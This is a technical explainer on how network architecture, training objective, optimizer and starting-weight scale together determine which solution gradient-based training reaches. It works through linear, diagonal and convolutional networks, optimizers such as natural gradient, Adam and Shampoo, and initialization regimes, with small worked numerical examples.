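# How network architecture and training objective together determine which solution training finds

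## Why fitting the data does not settle what a network learns

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program compares the network's outputs on a set of examples with the correct outputs and changes the weights in small steps until the outputs match. The goal is a function that also gives good outputs for inputs outside the examples, but matching the examples does not guarantee this, because many different functions match any finite set of examples.

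If the training inputs 1, 2 and 3 have the outputs 1, 2 and 3, the rule y = x fits all three points. So does y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the added product is zero at each training input. For the input 4, the first rule gives 4 and the second gives 10. A fourth training point would exclude at least one of these rules, but the same method would produce another rule that fits all four points. A large network has far more freedom in how it fits its training data, yet each training run ends at one particular function, called the solution.

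The architecture, the objective, the optimizer and the starting weights can all influence which solution training finds. The architecture is the fixed design of the network: its layers, which units connect to which, and which connections share a weight. The objective is the quantity that training reduces. It consists mainly of a loss, which measures error on the training examples, for instance as the squared difference between outputs and targets. Designers sometimes add an explicit penalty, such as one on large weights. The optimizer is the procedure that changes the weights, which normally start as random numbers. The basic optimizer is gradient descent, which computes the slope of the objective with respect to every weight and takes a small step downhill. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a slope estimated from a small random batch of examples. An interpolating network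 is one that fits every training example. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one solution over another, apart from the observed data.

### Why some bias is unavoidable

Suppose each input is labeled yes or no, and every possible labeling of the inputs is equally likely. For every labeling in which a learner's guess about an unseen input is right, another labeling matches it on all the training data but makes that guess wrong. Averaged over all labelings, every learner therefore scores 50% on unseen inputs. This result is one of a family of "no free lunch" theorems. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) credit it to Wolpert and Schaffer, who proved it in the 1990s.

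*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023), the notes of lectures by the learning theorist Nathan Srebro, gives a second version with a bound. For any learning rule that receives m examples, there is some problem on which its expected error is at least 1/2 − m/(2|X|), where |X| is the number of possible inputs, even though a perfect predictor for that problem exists. With 100 examples and 1,000 possible inputs, the bound is 0.45, slightly below the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin because the rule can memorize the examples.

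Nearly all the problems these theorems cover have no pattern in them. Goldblum and colleagues argue this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Almost every randomly drawn dataset is incompressible by this measure, but the labels of the real datasets they tested compressed well. They also reshaped tables of data into images and fed them to convolutional networks, which were designed for pictures. The networks still favoured simple labelings strongly enough to yield useful guarantees about test error. Untrained language models with random weights also favoured low-complexity sequences. So one bias can serve many real tasks, and the theorems give no reason to design a new one for each. They do imply that any successful learner has some bias, and that explaining its success requires identifying that bias.

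### Networks that can fit anything

The classical explanation attributed a model's bias to limits on what the model can represent. A straight line cannot pass through most large sets of scattered points, so when one does fit, that is evidence of a real pattern. On this view, a network with more weights than examples should do badly on new data.

In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Thirty-two hidden units were enough to bring the training error to zero, but the test error kept falling as they added more units, even with no regularization penalty in the objective. They suggested that the optimization leads to solutions with low complexity by some measure still to be identified, perhaps the norm (overall size) of the weights. They also asserted, but did not measure,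 that the vast majority of a large network's solutions with zero training error would generalize very badly.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the question pressing in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They randomly relabeled CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. A small version of the convolutional Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on test images, about the same as guessing. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any outputs on n examples with d input numbers each. For CIFAR-10 images cropped as in their experiments, this is roughly 102,000 weights.

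If an architecture can fit any labels on these images, the limits of what it can represent cannot explain why it does well on test images after training on the true labels. With the true labels and no explicit regularization, the Inception network scored 85.75% on test images, while a fully connected network of similar size, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, scored 52.39%. Both networks fit the same training data with 100% accuracy, but what they learned was very different. Architecture was not the only difference between them, since the initial learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps) was ten times larger for Inception.

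A preference of this sort is usually called *implicit regularization*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it as a preference among solutions that comes from the training algorithm, the starting weights, the parameterization and the path of training, with no explicit penalty in the objective. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) prefers the term "implicit inductive bias" for the same phenomenon, because regularization in the strict sense gives up some fit in exchange for simplicity, whereas here the preference only selects among solutions that fit the data perfectly.

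A model with two weights is enough to show that fitting the data does not settle what a model learns. Suppose the model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the output 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 has zero loss. Gradient descent from (0, 0) always steps along the direction (1, 2), so it stops at w = (1, 2), the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. Gerbelot and colleagues state the general result that gradient descent from zero finds the solution of least Euclidean norm on any least-squares problem with more unknowns than equations. Coordinate descent, which at each step changes only the weight that lowers the loss fastest, changes w₂ every time and stops at (0, 2.5). For the new input (1, 0), the gradient descent solution predicts 1 and the coordinate descent solution predicts 0.

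### How architecture and objective combine

The objective's loss term scores functions. It depends on the network's outputs, and two settings of the weights that compute the same function get the same score. (A penalty on the weights is an exception, because it acts on them directly.) The architecture supplies the parameter-to-function map, the rule that assigns to each setting of the weights θ a function f_θ. Training works only with the two in succession:

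L(θ) = loss(f_θ(data))

The loss landscape is this quantity L as a function of the weights. Changing either factor changes the landscape, even if the set of available functions stays the same. For example, a network that computes wx and one that computes uvx can represent exactly the same functions. If both are trained to output 1 for the input 1, the squared loss for the first is (w − 1)², a simple bowl. For the second it is (uv − 1)², which has a curved valley of solutions where uv = 1 and a flat spot at u = v = 0, where gradient descent does not move even though the loss is not at its minimum.

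Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, call such a flat spot spurious because it comes from the parameterization and has no counterpart among the functions themselves. Their main theorem concerns linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn. It shows that the architecture and the loss together determine whether these networks can have bad local minima, where the loss is lower than at nearby points but higher than at the best solution. If no layer is narrow enough to restrict which linear maps the network can compute, there are no bad local minima for any smooth convex (bowl-shaped) loss. If some layer is that narrow, there are still none for the squared loss, but there can be many for other smooth convex losses.

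### How the predictions move

We need more than the shape of the loss landscape to know which path training takes through it. For gradient descent with very small steps, *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives a short derivation of this path that holds at any network width. Let f be the list of the network's predictions on the training inputs, and let J be the table of derivatives of those predictions with respect to the weights, with one row per prediction and one column per weight.

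1. Gradient descent moves the weights against the slope of L. By the chain rule that slope is Jᵀ grad_f(loss), so dθ/dt = −Jᵀ grad_f(loss), up to a constant for the learning rate.
2. When the weights move, the predictions move by J times as much: df/dt = J dθ/dt.
3. Substituting the first line into the second gives df/dt = −K grad_f(loss), with K = J Jᵀ.

The factor grad_f(loss) comes from the objective and determines how each prediction should change to reduce the error. K depends on the architecture and the current weights. Each of its entries measures how much a step that corrects one prediction also shifts another. The larger K is for a pattern of change across the predictions, the faster training makes that change. At the input x = 1, K is 1 for the network wx and u² + v² for the network uvx, so uvx learns slowly when its weights are near zero and faster as they grow.

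With a squared loss and a constant K, the error in each independent pattern of change shrinks like e^(−λt), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue (strength) of K. At time 1, an error with λ = 10 is almost zero, while one with λ = 0.1 is still at about 90% of its original size. In general, K changes during training because the derivatives in J change with the weights. It stays nearly constant only in the lazy regime, where the weights hardly move.

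One might think that speed ceases to matter once training has run long enough to fit everything. On the training inputs that is right. But the loss contains no term for a new input x, so the prediction there moves only because x shares weights with the training inputs, and K measures the sharing. With a squared loss and a constant, invertible K, training ends at

f_final(x) = f_start(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f_start(X))

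where X and y are the training inputs and targets, and K(x, X) links the new input to them. In the two-weight example K is 1² + 2² = 5 and the link between (1, 0) and (1, 2) is 1, so the formula gives 1/5 × 5 = 1, as before. The optimizer enters at the same place. If it rescales the steps by a matrix P, then K becomes J P Jᵀ. For coordinate descent in that example, P lets only the second weight move, the link falls to zero, and the prediction stays at 0.

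### What a network can represent and what training reaches

An architecture limits which functions a network can represent, and it makes some of those functions much easier to reach than others. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, separated these effects by training networks to reproduce a single image, a handwritten 7. A network could fit this example perfectly either by copying its input or by outputting the same 7 for every input. They checked that every architecture they studied could represent copying. A convolutional layer, which slides the same small filter across the whole image, can copy its input using a filter with a one at its centre and zeros elsewhere.

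Convolutional networks of up to five layers learned to copy their input fairly accurately, with some flaws at the image borders. Networks with 20 layers learned a constant function and produced the 7 for every input. At intermediate depths, the outputs matched neither copying nor the constant function and looked like those of an edge detector. Making the 20-layer network about ten times wider made little difference.

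Fully connected networks failed in another way. Given a new image, a one-layer network output the training image, scaled by how closely the new image resembled it, plus noise from the random starting weights. The equation with K predicts this, because a one-layer linear network links two images by their inner product, so training on the 7 does not change the prediction for an image orthogonal to it. Deeper fully connected networks tended towards the constant function, even when they were linear and the added layers let them represent essentially no new functions.

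Whether training reaches a given solution depends on more than the architecture. After training on 60,000 digits instead of one, a 20-layer convolutional network learned to copy its input reasonably well, even for patterns that looked nothing like digits. The random starting weights also had a large effect on which rule the network learned.

### A proposed order of importance

Srebro ranks these influences in his lectures. Gerbelot and colleagues name the architecture as the biggest contributor, because it determines how weights map to functions and, through that map, the geometry of the search among functions. The geometry of the search among weights comes second, for example whether the optimizer keeps the Euclidean norm small, as gradient descent does above, or the sum of absolute values, as coordinate descent does. Other optimization choices, such as starting weights, batch size and step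 size, come last.

The order is a judgement drawn from a handful of worked examples, mostly linear models and very wide networks, and no one has measured all three on a common scale. The same lectures also include a case in which the size of the starting weights, though ranked last, changes the kind of solution a model reaches. Pascanu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the optimizer can also change the kind of solution and should be used alongside architecture to build in a bias. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), the optimizer's bias is essential when examples are few, and the architecture's becomes increasingly important as they accumulate. *Deep lifts* (2026) cites four studies since 2024 on how the bias divides between optimizer and architecture. The ranking is best treated as a hypothesis,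 and linear networks are the easiest place to begin testing it because the end point of their training can be worked out on paper.

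## Three linear networks that compute the same functions and learn different ones

A linear classifier multiplies each number in its input x by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the sum is positive and no if it is negative. Let β be the list of these weights, so that the sum is β·x. We can also build this classifier as a network with several layers and no nonlinear step between them. A chain of linear maps is a linear map, so the extra layers add weights but no new functions. If two such networks learn different classifiers from the same data, with the same objective and the same optimizer, the difference cannot come from which functions they can represent.

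The relevant theorems assume linearly separable data, meaning that at least one β puts every training example on the correct side. Usually many do. Infinitely many directions of β fit the labels when each input has more numbers than there are training examples (Vardi, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, 2022).

### The direction that gradient descent takes

For a training example x with label y = ±1, the quantity m = y β·x is positive when the classifier is right. The example's logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which falls towards zero as m grows but never reaches it. Once β classifies every example correctly, doubling β lowers the loss further, so training has no finite end point and the weights grow without limit. Only the direction of β affects the predicted labels, so the direction β converges to determines the trained classifier.

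Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent applied directly to β settles in the direction that solves this problem:

minimize ‖β‖₂ subject to y β·x ≥ 1 for every training example

Here ‖β‖₂ is the Euclidean length of β. The solution is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The theorem holds for any linearly separable dataset, any starting weights, any fixed step size below a certain limit, and any smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss. The training objective contains no term for the margin or the length of β.

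The exponential tail of the loss explains the result. Each example pulls β towards the correct side with a strength of about e^(−m). If one example has m = 10 and another has m = 20, the first pulls about 22,000 times as hard, and the ratio keeps growing as β grows. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins matter, and β becomes a sum of those examples with positive coefficients, the condition that identifies the maximum-margin solution. Losses with heavier tails, such as polynomial ones, do not lead to that solution, according to later work that Soudry and colleagues cite. The shape of the loss's tail therefore helps determine which solution training finds, even among losses that all reward correct classification.

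The direction of β converges very slowly. The loss falls like 1/t after t steps, but for almost all datasets the distance between that direction and its limit shrinks only like 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the distance. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 400 and 4,000, when the training error was already below 0.1%, the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The linear theory predicts this combination, because growing weights make a model more confident about the examples it still gets wrong. A 0.2-point drop in error in one network is weak evidence that a margin was improving, but the rise in the loss is clear.

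### Three ways to build the same classifier

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, kept gradient descent and the type of loss and changed how the network builds β. They considered three architectures, each with a single output:

- In a **fully connected** network, β is a product of weight matrices.
- In a **diagonal** network, each layer has one weight per input number and never mixes the inputs. With two layers of weights u and v, the network computes βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ.
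- In a **full-width convolutional** network, each filter is as wide as the whole input and wraps around at the ends. A last layer combines the results into one number.

Each architecture can produce every β. For fully connected networks of any depth, the theorem gives the same maximum-margin direction as before. A two-layer convolutional network instead ends at the β that satisfies the same constraints with the smallest sum of the absolute values of its Fourier coefficients. The Fourier transform rewrites β as a sum of waves, with one coefficient for each frequency. Solutions that minimize this sum of absolute values tend to use few frequencies.

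At other depths, a convolutional network with L layers settles at a stationary point of the problem of minimizing ‖β̂‖ₚ, where β̂ is the Fourier transform of β, p = 2/L, and ‖z‖ₚ = (Σ|zᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). At a stationary point, no small permitted change lowers the quantity to first order, but the point may not be the minimum. Diagonal networks follow the same pattern with β in place of β̂. *Depth Without the Magic* (Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár, 2021) states that they converge to the separator with the smallest 2/L-norm. The patterns match because convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients one by one, so a full-width convolutional network is a diagonal network in Fourier coordinates.

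The proofs use the exponential loss e^(−m), but Gunasekar and colleagues expect the results to carry over to the logistic loss, which has the same tail. The theorems hold for almost all separable datasets and almost all starting weights, with limits on the step size. They assume without proving that training drives the loss to zero, that the weights converge to a direction that separates the data, and that the gradient with respect to β also converges in direction. The convolutional case adds a similar assumption about the phases of the Fourier coefficients.

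### One training point, three classifiers

Take a single training example, x = (1, 2) with label +1, and two-layer networks. The constraint is β₁ + 2β₂ ≥ 1.

The fully connected network minimizes the Euclidean length. The shortest β that meets the constraint is (0.2, 0.4), which has the direction (1, 2).

The diagonal network minimizes |β₁| + |β₂|. A unit of β₂ adds as much to this sum as a unit of β₁ but contributes twice as much to the constraint, so the solution is (0, 0.5), which has direction (0, 1).

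For the convolutional network, the Fourier coefficients of a two-number β are (β₁ + β₂)/√2 and (β₁ − β₂)/√2. Their absolute values sum to √2 times the larger of |β₁| and |β₂|. Minimizing that larger value requires β₁ and β₂ to be equal, which gives (1/3, 1/3) and the direction (1, 1).

All three solutions give exactly 1 on the training example. On two new inputs, the learned directions produce these sums:

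| Network | Learned direction | Input (3, −1) | Input (1, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | (1, 2) | 1 (yes) | −0.6 (no) |
| Diagonal | (0, 1) | −1 (no) | −0.8 (no) |
| Convolutional | (1, 1) | 2 (yes) | 0.2 (yes) |

Any two of the trained networks give different outputs on at least one input. The data, the loss, the optimizer and the set of functions the network can compute are the same in all three rows.

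### How the size of the weights becomes a penalty on functions

Gradient descent updates the network's weights θ. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that in all three architectures, θ converges in direction to a stationary point of the same problem: minimize ‖θ‖², the sum of all squared weights, subject to y β·x ≥ 1 for every example. The architectures differ in how large ‖θ‖² must be to represent a given β.

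For one coordinate of a two-layer diagonal network, w = uv. Since (|u| − |v|)² cannot be negative, u² + v² ≥ 2|u||v| = 2|w|. Therefore

(u² + v²)/2 ≥ |w|

with equality when |u| = |v| = √|w|. The cheapest way to build w costs |w|. Adding up the coordinates, the cheapest way to build β costs |β₁| + |β₂| + …, which is the quantity that the diagonal network minimized in the example.

A two-layer fully connected network computes β = Wv, where W is a matrix and v is a list of output weights. The length of β is at most ‖W‖‖v‖, where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. The same inequality then gives a minimum penalty of ‖β‖₂. This minimum depends only on the length of β because a full matrix can produce an output in any direction without increasing the penalty. In the diagonal network, by contrast, each weight belongs to one input, so a β that uses many inputs needs many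 nonzero weights.

We can also check the convolutional case by hand. With a filter (a, b) and output weights (c, d), the two-input network has β₁ + β₂ = (a + b)(c + d)/√2 and β₁ − β₂ = (a − b)(c − d)/√2. The sum and the difference are each a product of two factors, with no factor in common, so the network is diagonal in the sum and the difference. Using only one of them requires the smallest weights. For x = (1, 2) the sum is more useful than the difference, so training makes β₁ − β₂ negligible relative to β₁ + β₂.

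In a diagonal network with L layers, the smallest sum of squared weights that gives one coordinate the value w is L|w|^(2/L). Compare β = (1, 0) with β = (0.5, 0.5). At depth two, both require the same sum. At depth three, leaving out the common factor L, the first requires 1 and the second 1.26, so spreading the weight over two inputs requires a larger sum. The difference grows with depth. For a fully connected network, the smallest sum is L‖β‖₂^(2/L), which still depends on β only through its length, so depth has no effect on the network's solution.

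The same preference appears during training. For a diagonal coordinate, the speed K is again u² + v², which equals 2|w| when |u| = |v|, so coordinates that are already large move faster. In the example, if all weights start equal and positive, log β₂ rises twice as fast as log β₁, and the ratio β₁/β₂ falls towards zero. The size of the starting weights also affects how soon a run gets close to this limit.

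In deeper networks, a stationary point may not minimize the norm. For a three-layer diagonal network and the same training example, the stationary points lie in the directions (0, 1), (1, 0) and (8, 1), and only (0, 1) minimizes the 2/3-norm. If each coordinate starts with three equal positive weights and the steps are very small, the training path can be solved exactly. The architecture narrows the options to a few sparse solutions, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches. Training ends at (0, 1) if β₁ starts less than eight times as large as β₂, and at (1, 0) if β₁ starts more than eight times as large.

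### An optimizer can imitate an architecture

We can also keep the plain linear model and change the optimizer. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, by the same group (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018), studies steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss most for its size. Different measures of size give different optimizers. Euclidean length gives ordinary gradient descent. The sum of absolute values gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope. The largest absolute value gives sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its slope.

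Their theorem covers steepest descent under any norm. On separable data with the exponential loss and small enough steps, it reaches the largest possible margin relative to that norm from any starting weights. For x = (1, 2), the slope for β₂ is always twice the slope for β₁. Coordinate descent therefore changes only β₂ and ends in the direction (0, 1), while sign descent raises both weights equally and ends in the direction (1, 1).

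These are the directions that the diagonal and convolutional networks learned with ordinary gradient descent. Coordinate descent matches the two-layer diagonal network for inputs of any length, since both minimize the sum of absolute weights. Sign descent matches the convolutional network only for inputs with two numbers, because for longer inputs the sum of absolute Fourier coefficients is no longer proportional to the largest weight.

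We can also replace an architecture with an optimizer, using mirror descent. Gerbelot and colleagues describe mirror descent as a general form of gradient descent that keeps each step short by a chosen measure of distance other than the Euclidean one. In a two-layer diagonal network with |u| = |v|, each βᵢ moves at 2|βᵢ| times its slope. This rule involves only β, so we could apply it to the plain linear model and get the same path. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) derives such a correspondence for deeper diagonal networks, with a perturbation that disappears as the step size goes to zero. In these models, whether we attribute the bias to the architecture or to the optimizer is partly a choice of description.

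The simple link between optimizer and solution also depends on the objective. With the squared loss, the end point of steepest descent can change with the step size. Even with infinitely small steps, it may not be the solution that fits the data and is closest to the start in the chosen norm. Gunasekar and colleagues demonstrate this with two training examples and three weights. With the exponential loss, the weights grow without limit and the influence of the early steps fades. Even then, coordinate descent can miss the maximum margin if it always takes the step length that lowers the loss most, because such steps can become infinitely large.

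### Taking the architecture out with natural gradient descent

If architecture matters because gradient descent acts on the weights, then an optimizer whose steps don't depend on how the weights encode the function should remove architecture's effect. Natural gradient descent is close to such an optimizer. It measures the size of a step by how much the step changes the model's predicted probabilities, which are the same for any two networks that compute the same function.

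Natural gradient descent can remove the architecture's effect on how the training predictions change. When an optimizer rescales its steps by a matrix P, the K in the equation for the predictions becomes J P Jᵀ. Natural gradient descent sets P to the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which for logistic loss is F = JᵀDJ up to a constant. D is a diagonal matrix with the entry p(1 − p) for each training example, where p is the predicted probability of a yes. If the rows of J are independent, J F⁻¹ Jᵀ equals D⁻¹ (with a pseudo-inverse where F has no inverse), which doesn't depend on J. Each training prediction then changes independently of the others, at a speed that depends only on its current value and its label.

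The result is a different kind of classifier. Kerekes and colleagues prove that, with at least as many weights as examples, the outputs for all training examples eventually grow at the same rate, positive for one label and negative for the other. The solution resembles a least-squares fit to the labels +1 and −1, in which every example counts and those near the decision boundary no longer dominate. Stretching one of the inputs also leaves the training predictions unchanged, so no fixed norm of β can describe the bias.

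The proof requires infinitely small steps and matching starting points, and its conclusion is about predictions on the training set. If the training examples span all input directions, those predictions determine β, and the architecture no longer affects a linear classifier. With one example and two inputs, the predictions don't determine β. Using the pseudo-inverse on the diagonal network's weights then changes only the speed of training, and the network still ends at (0, 1).

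Kerekes and colleagues tested the theory on three tasks. On a small two-input dataset, a plain linear model trained with ordinary gradient descent learned the large-margin boundary, while a deep diagonal network learned a boundary aligned with one axis. With natural gradient descent, both models learned the same boundary, which differed from the previous two.

A larger test used inputs of 1,000 random numbers, of which only the first 20 affected the label. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, two- and three-layer diagonal networks trained by ordinary gradient descent reached up to 90% accuracy on new data, while natural gradient descent did no better than guessing. Natural gradient descent still did worse than ordinary gradient descent with more than 1,000 examples. Estimating the Fisher matrix from a much larger sample helped, but it still did worse. A four-layer diagonal network did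 only about as well as the plain linear model, which the researchers attribute to stopping training after two million steps. The task suits diagonal networks because it was designed to have a sparse solution.

They also trained products of matrices to fill in the missing entries of a table. Ordinary gradient descent on two or more matrices recovered missing entries, but natural gradient descent changed only the entries it had data for, so it failed to recover the others. Depth affects both where training starts and the path it takes, so they ran a control in which a two-layer model started out like a six-layer one. This change had a negligible effect on the results, which suggests that the path was responsible. They do not conclude that natural gradient descent generalizes badly in all settings, and they cite work in which it has an advantage when the labels are noisy.

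### Adam, Muon and Shampoo

Most people who train large networks use optimizers that adapt the step for each weight. AdaGrad, an early example, divides each weight's step by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients for that weight. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that these sums stay finite on separable data. Early steps therefore have a lasting effect, and the final direction of the weights depends on their starting values and the step size.

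Adam, a widely used successor, divides a running average of the slope by a running measure of its typical size. Soudry and colleagues compared it with gradient descent on a small separable dataset with one input stretched by a factor of 20. After two million passes through the data, Adam had fitted every example but had not reached the Euclidean maximum margin, while gradient descent, with or without momentum, was converging to it. Without the running averages, Adam divides each slope by its absolute value and becomes sign descent. The steepest-descent theorem then suggests that training will reach a large margin relative to the largest weight, and that in the worked example it will move toward the direction (1, 1).

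Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a unit and makes the update equally strong in all the directions it acts on. Without momentum, and ignoring step length, this is steepest descent in the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The same theorem would then predict a large margin relative to the spectral norm for a linear model. These predictions apply to simplified versions of Adam and Muon on linear models and don't prove how the optimizers used in practice behave. The general idea that different optimizers are forms of gradient descent under different norms comes from Bernstein and Newhouse, whom Pascanu and colleagues cite to support their argument.

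Pascanu and colleagues argue that the optimizer affects not only accuracy on new data but also how a network organizes information and how much it forgets when it learns something new. They trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels scrambled in a different order. Some networks were trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changing one weight affects the slope of the loss for another. These networks forgot less than those trained with SGD or AdamW, a variant of Adam. Their hidden features also occupied fewer dimensions, even when training started from the same weights. In another test, a network learned the digits two classes at a time. Performance on the earlier digits fell much more sharply with Adam than with Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not help.

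Pascanu and colleagues compare these tests to thought experiments, and the networks are tiny by current standards. The tests still show that one architecture can reach solutions with different internal structure. This matters in practice because someone who adapts a large pretrained model usually cannot change its architecture but can still choose the optimizer. The natural-gradient results are not a case against all methods of this type, because Shampoo belongs to the same family and its bias helped here.

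### Designing a bias on purpose

Most of this research starts with a network and works out its bias. *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with the desired solutions and constructs a way of encoding the weights that leads to them.

They begin with w = uv. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent never changes the difference u² − v². An SGD step of finite size multiplies it by 1 − η²g², where η is the step size and g is the slope of the loss on that batch with respect to w. When the steps are small enough and the slopes keep fluctuating, the difference shrinks to zero, so SGD tends to make u and v equal in size. For a given w, u² + v² has its minimum, 2|w|, when they are equal in size. According to a calculation based on the volume of weight settings near that balance, small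 values of w are favoured.

To favour the values −1 and +1, they replace uv with

h(u, v) = v(3u² − v² + 3)/2

This function equals 1 at (0, 1) and −1 at (0, −1), and both of its slopes are zero at those points, so a gradient step leaves the weights there unchanged. The test was a physics problem with 60 units, where each pair has an interaction of +1 or −1. The model had to recover all 1,770 interactions from 1,062 measurements of the total energy. With the new encoding, its errors added up to less than 10⁻¹⁵. An ordinary linear model with an explicit penalty for values other than ±1 did almost as well. Without the penalty, the ordinary model's errors added up to 893, or about 0.5 per interaction.

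The experiment confirms that an encoding can replace a penalty under favourable conditions. The researchers knew the answers were all ±1 and tuned each method by comparing its output with the true interactions. They added random noise to the training targets only for the model with the new encoding, to keep the SGD steps fluctuating. All ten runs used the same interactions and measurements.

### How far this reaches nonlinear networks

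Part of the theory also holds for nonlinear networks that are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive number α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers by zero, are homogeneous if they have no added constants. Lyu and Li extended the margin result to homogeneous networks in 2020, showing that once such a network fits its training data well enough, gradient descent with a logistic or exponential loss heads towards a stationary point of the problem of minimizing ‖θ‖² subject to y f_θ(x) ≥ 1 for every example. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how to organize machine learning research, Lyu and Li also observed steadily growing margins in fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR.

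This result describes the weights, and it is harder to say what it implies for the function. In the linear networks, ‖θ‖² turned into an explicit penalty on β, which let us predict the answers on new inputs. Soudry and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to do this in general, and that many weight settings in a nonlinear network can share the same maximum margin. Gradient descent may have further biases that determine which one it reaches. Gunasekar and colleagues also warn that a stationary point among the weights can correspond to a function that fits the data but has no other special property. They avoided this problem for the linear networks with separate proofs for each architecture. A more recent proof by Cai and colleagues (2025), cited by Aladrah and colleagues, relaxes the homogeneity requirement by connecting gradient descent to margin maximization in non-homogeneous networks.

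Even among linear networks, small changes can alter which solution training finds. Training a two-layer fully connected network with several outputs favours a small sum of singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs), whereas training the same linear map directly favours a small Euclidean length. The result that depth has no effect therefore holds only for a single output. The convolutional theorem assumes filters as wide as the input, while image networks normally use filters a few pixels wide, run many of them in parallel and place nonlinear steps between the layers. Gunasekar and colleagues expect the bias of such networks to be related to sparsity in frequency, but have not proved it.

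## The size of the starting weights, and depth in matrix completion

With the logistic loss of the previous section, the weights grow without limit, so the early steps of a long enough run have little effect on the solution. With the squared loss, training ends at finite weights as soon as the outputs match the targets, and the solution depends on how far the weights had to move from their starting values. The same architecture and objective can therefore produce a range of solutions.

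### From a sparse solution to a spread-out one

In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) worked out this range exactly for diagonal networks. A linear model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, illustrates their calculation. Its only training example is the input x = (1, 2) with target 2, so every w with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 fits.

The network builds each weight as wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and u₁, u₂, v₁ and v₂ all start at the same positive number a. The subtraction allows wᵢ to be negative and makes both weights start at zero, so runs with different values of a begin from the same function. The error is r = w₁ + 2w₂ − 2, and gradient descent reduces r² with very small steps.

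1. The chain rule gives duᵢ/dt = −4r xᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 4r xᵢvᵢ. Each weight changes in proportion to its own size.
2. Therefore uᵢ = a e^(s xᵢ/2) and vᵢ = a e^(−s xᵢ/2), where s is −8 times the error added up over time.
3. Squaring and subtracting gives wᵢ = a²(e^(s xᵢ) − e^(−s xᵢ)) = 2a² sinh(s xᵢ).

Both weights share the same s, and its final value follows from the condition w₁ + 2w₂ = 2.

| Starting weights a | s | w₁ | w₂ | Output for the new input (3, −1) |
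|---|---|---|---|---|
| limit a → 0 | grows without limit | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 0.995 | −0.97 |
| 0.1 | 2.28 | 0.10 | 0.95 | −0.66 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| limit a → ∞ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Every row fits the training example, but the output for the new input changes sign. sinh(z) is close to z when z is small and grows exponentially when z is large. When a is large, a small s is enough to fit the example, so w is almost proportional to x and close to the solution of least Euclidean norm. When a is small, s has to be large. At a = 0.01, w₂ is about 100 times as large as w₁ after training, although the second input is only twice the first.

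The same reasoning covers any number of inputs and examples. If training fits the data, Woodworth and colleagues prove, it ends at the solution that minimizes

Q(w) = a² Σ q(wᵢ/a²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large a favors solutions with a small sum of squares. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|, so a very small a favors solutions with a small sum of absolute values. Choosing the fitting weights closest to the starting weights gives the same solution as gradient descent in both limits, but not in between.

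A moderately large a is enough to come close to the least-squares-norm solution, but on some problems a must be exponentially small to come close to the sparse one. A small start also slows training, because the loss is nearly flat around the point where all weights are zero. But it can greatly reduce the number of examples the network needs. If only r of d inputs affect the target, that number grows like r log d with a small start and like d with a large one, even though the network fits its training data perfectly in both cases.

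The relative sizes of the starting weights also affect the solution, except in the sparse limit. If u₁ and v₁ start twice as large as u₂ and v₂, the large-start solution in the example changes from (0.4, 0.8) to (1, 0.5), but the small-start limit is still (0, 1).

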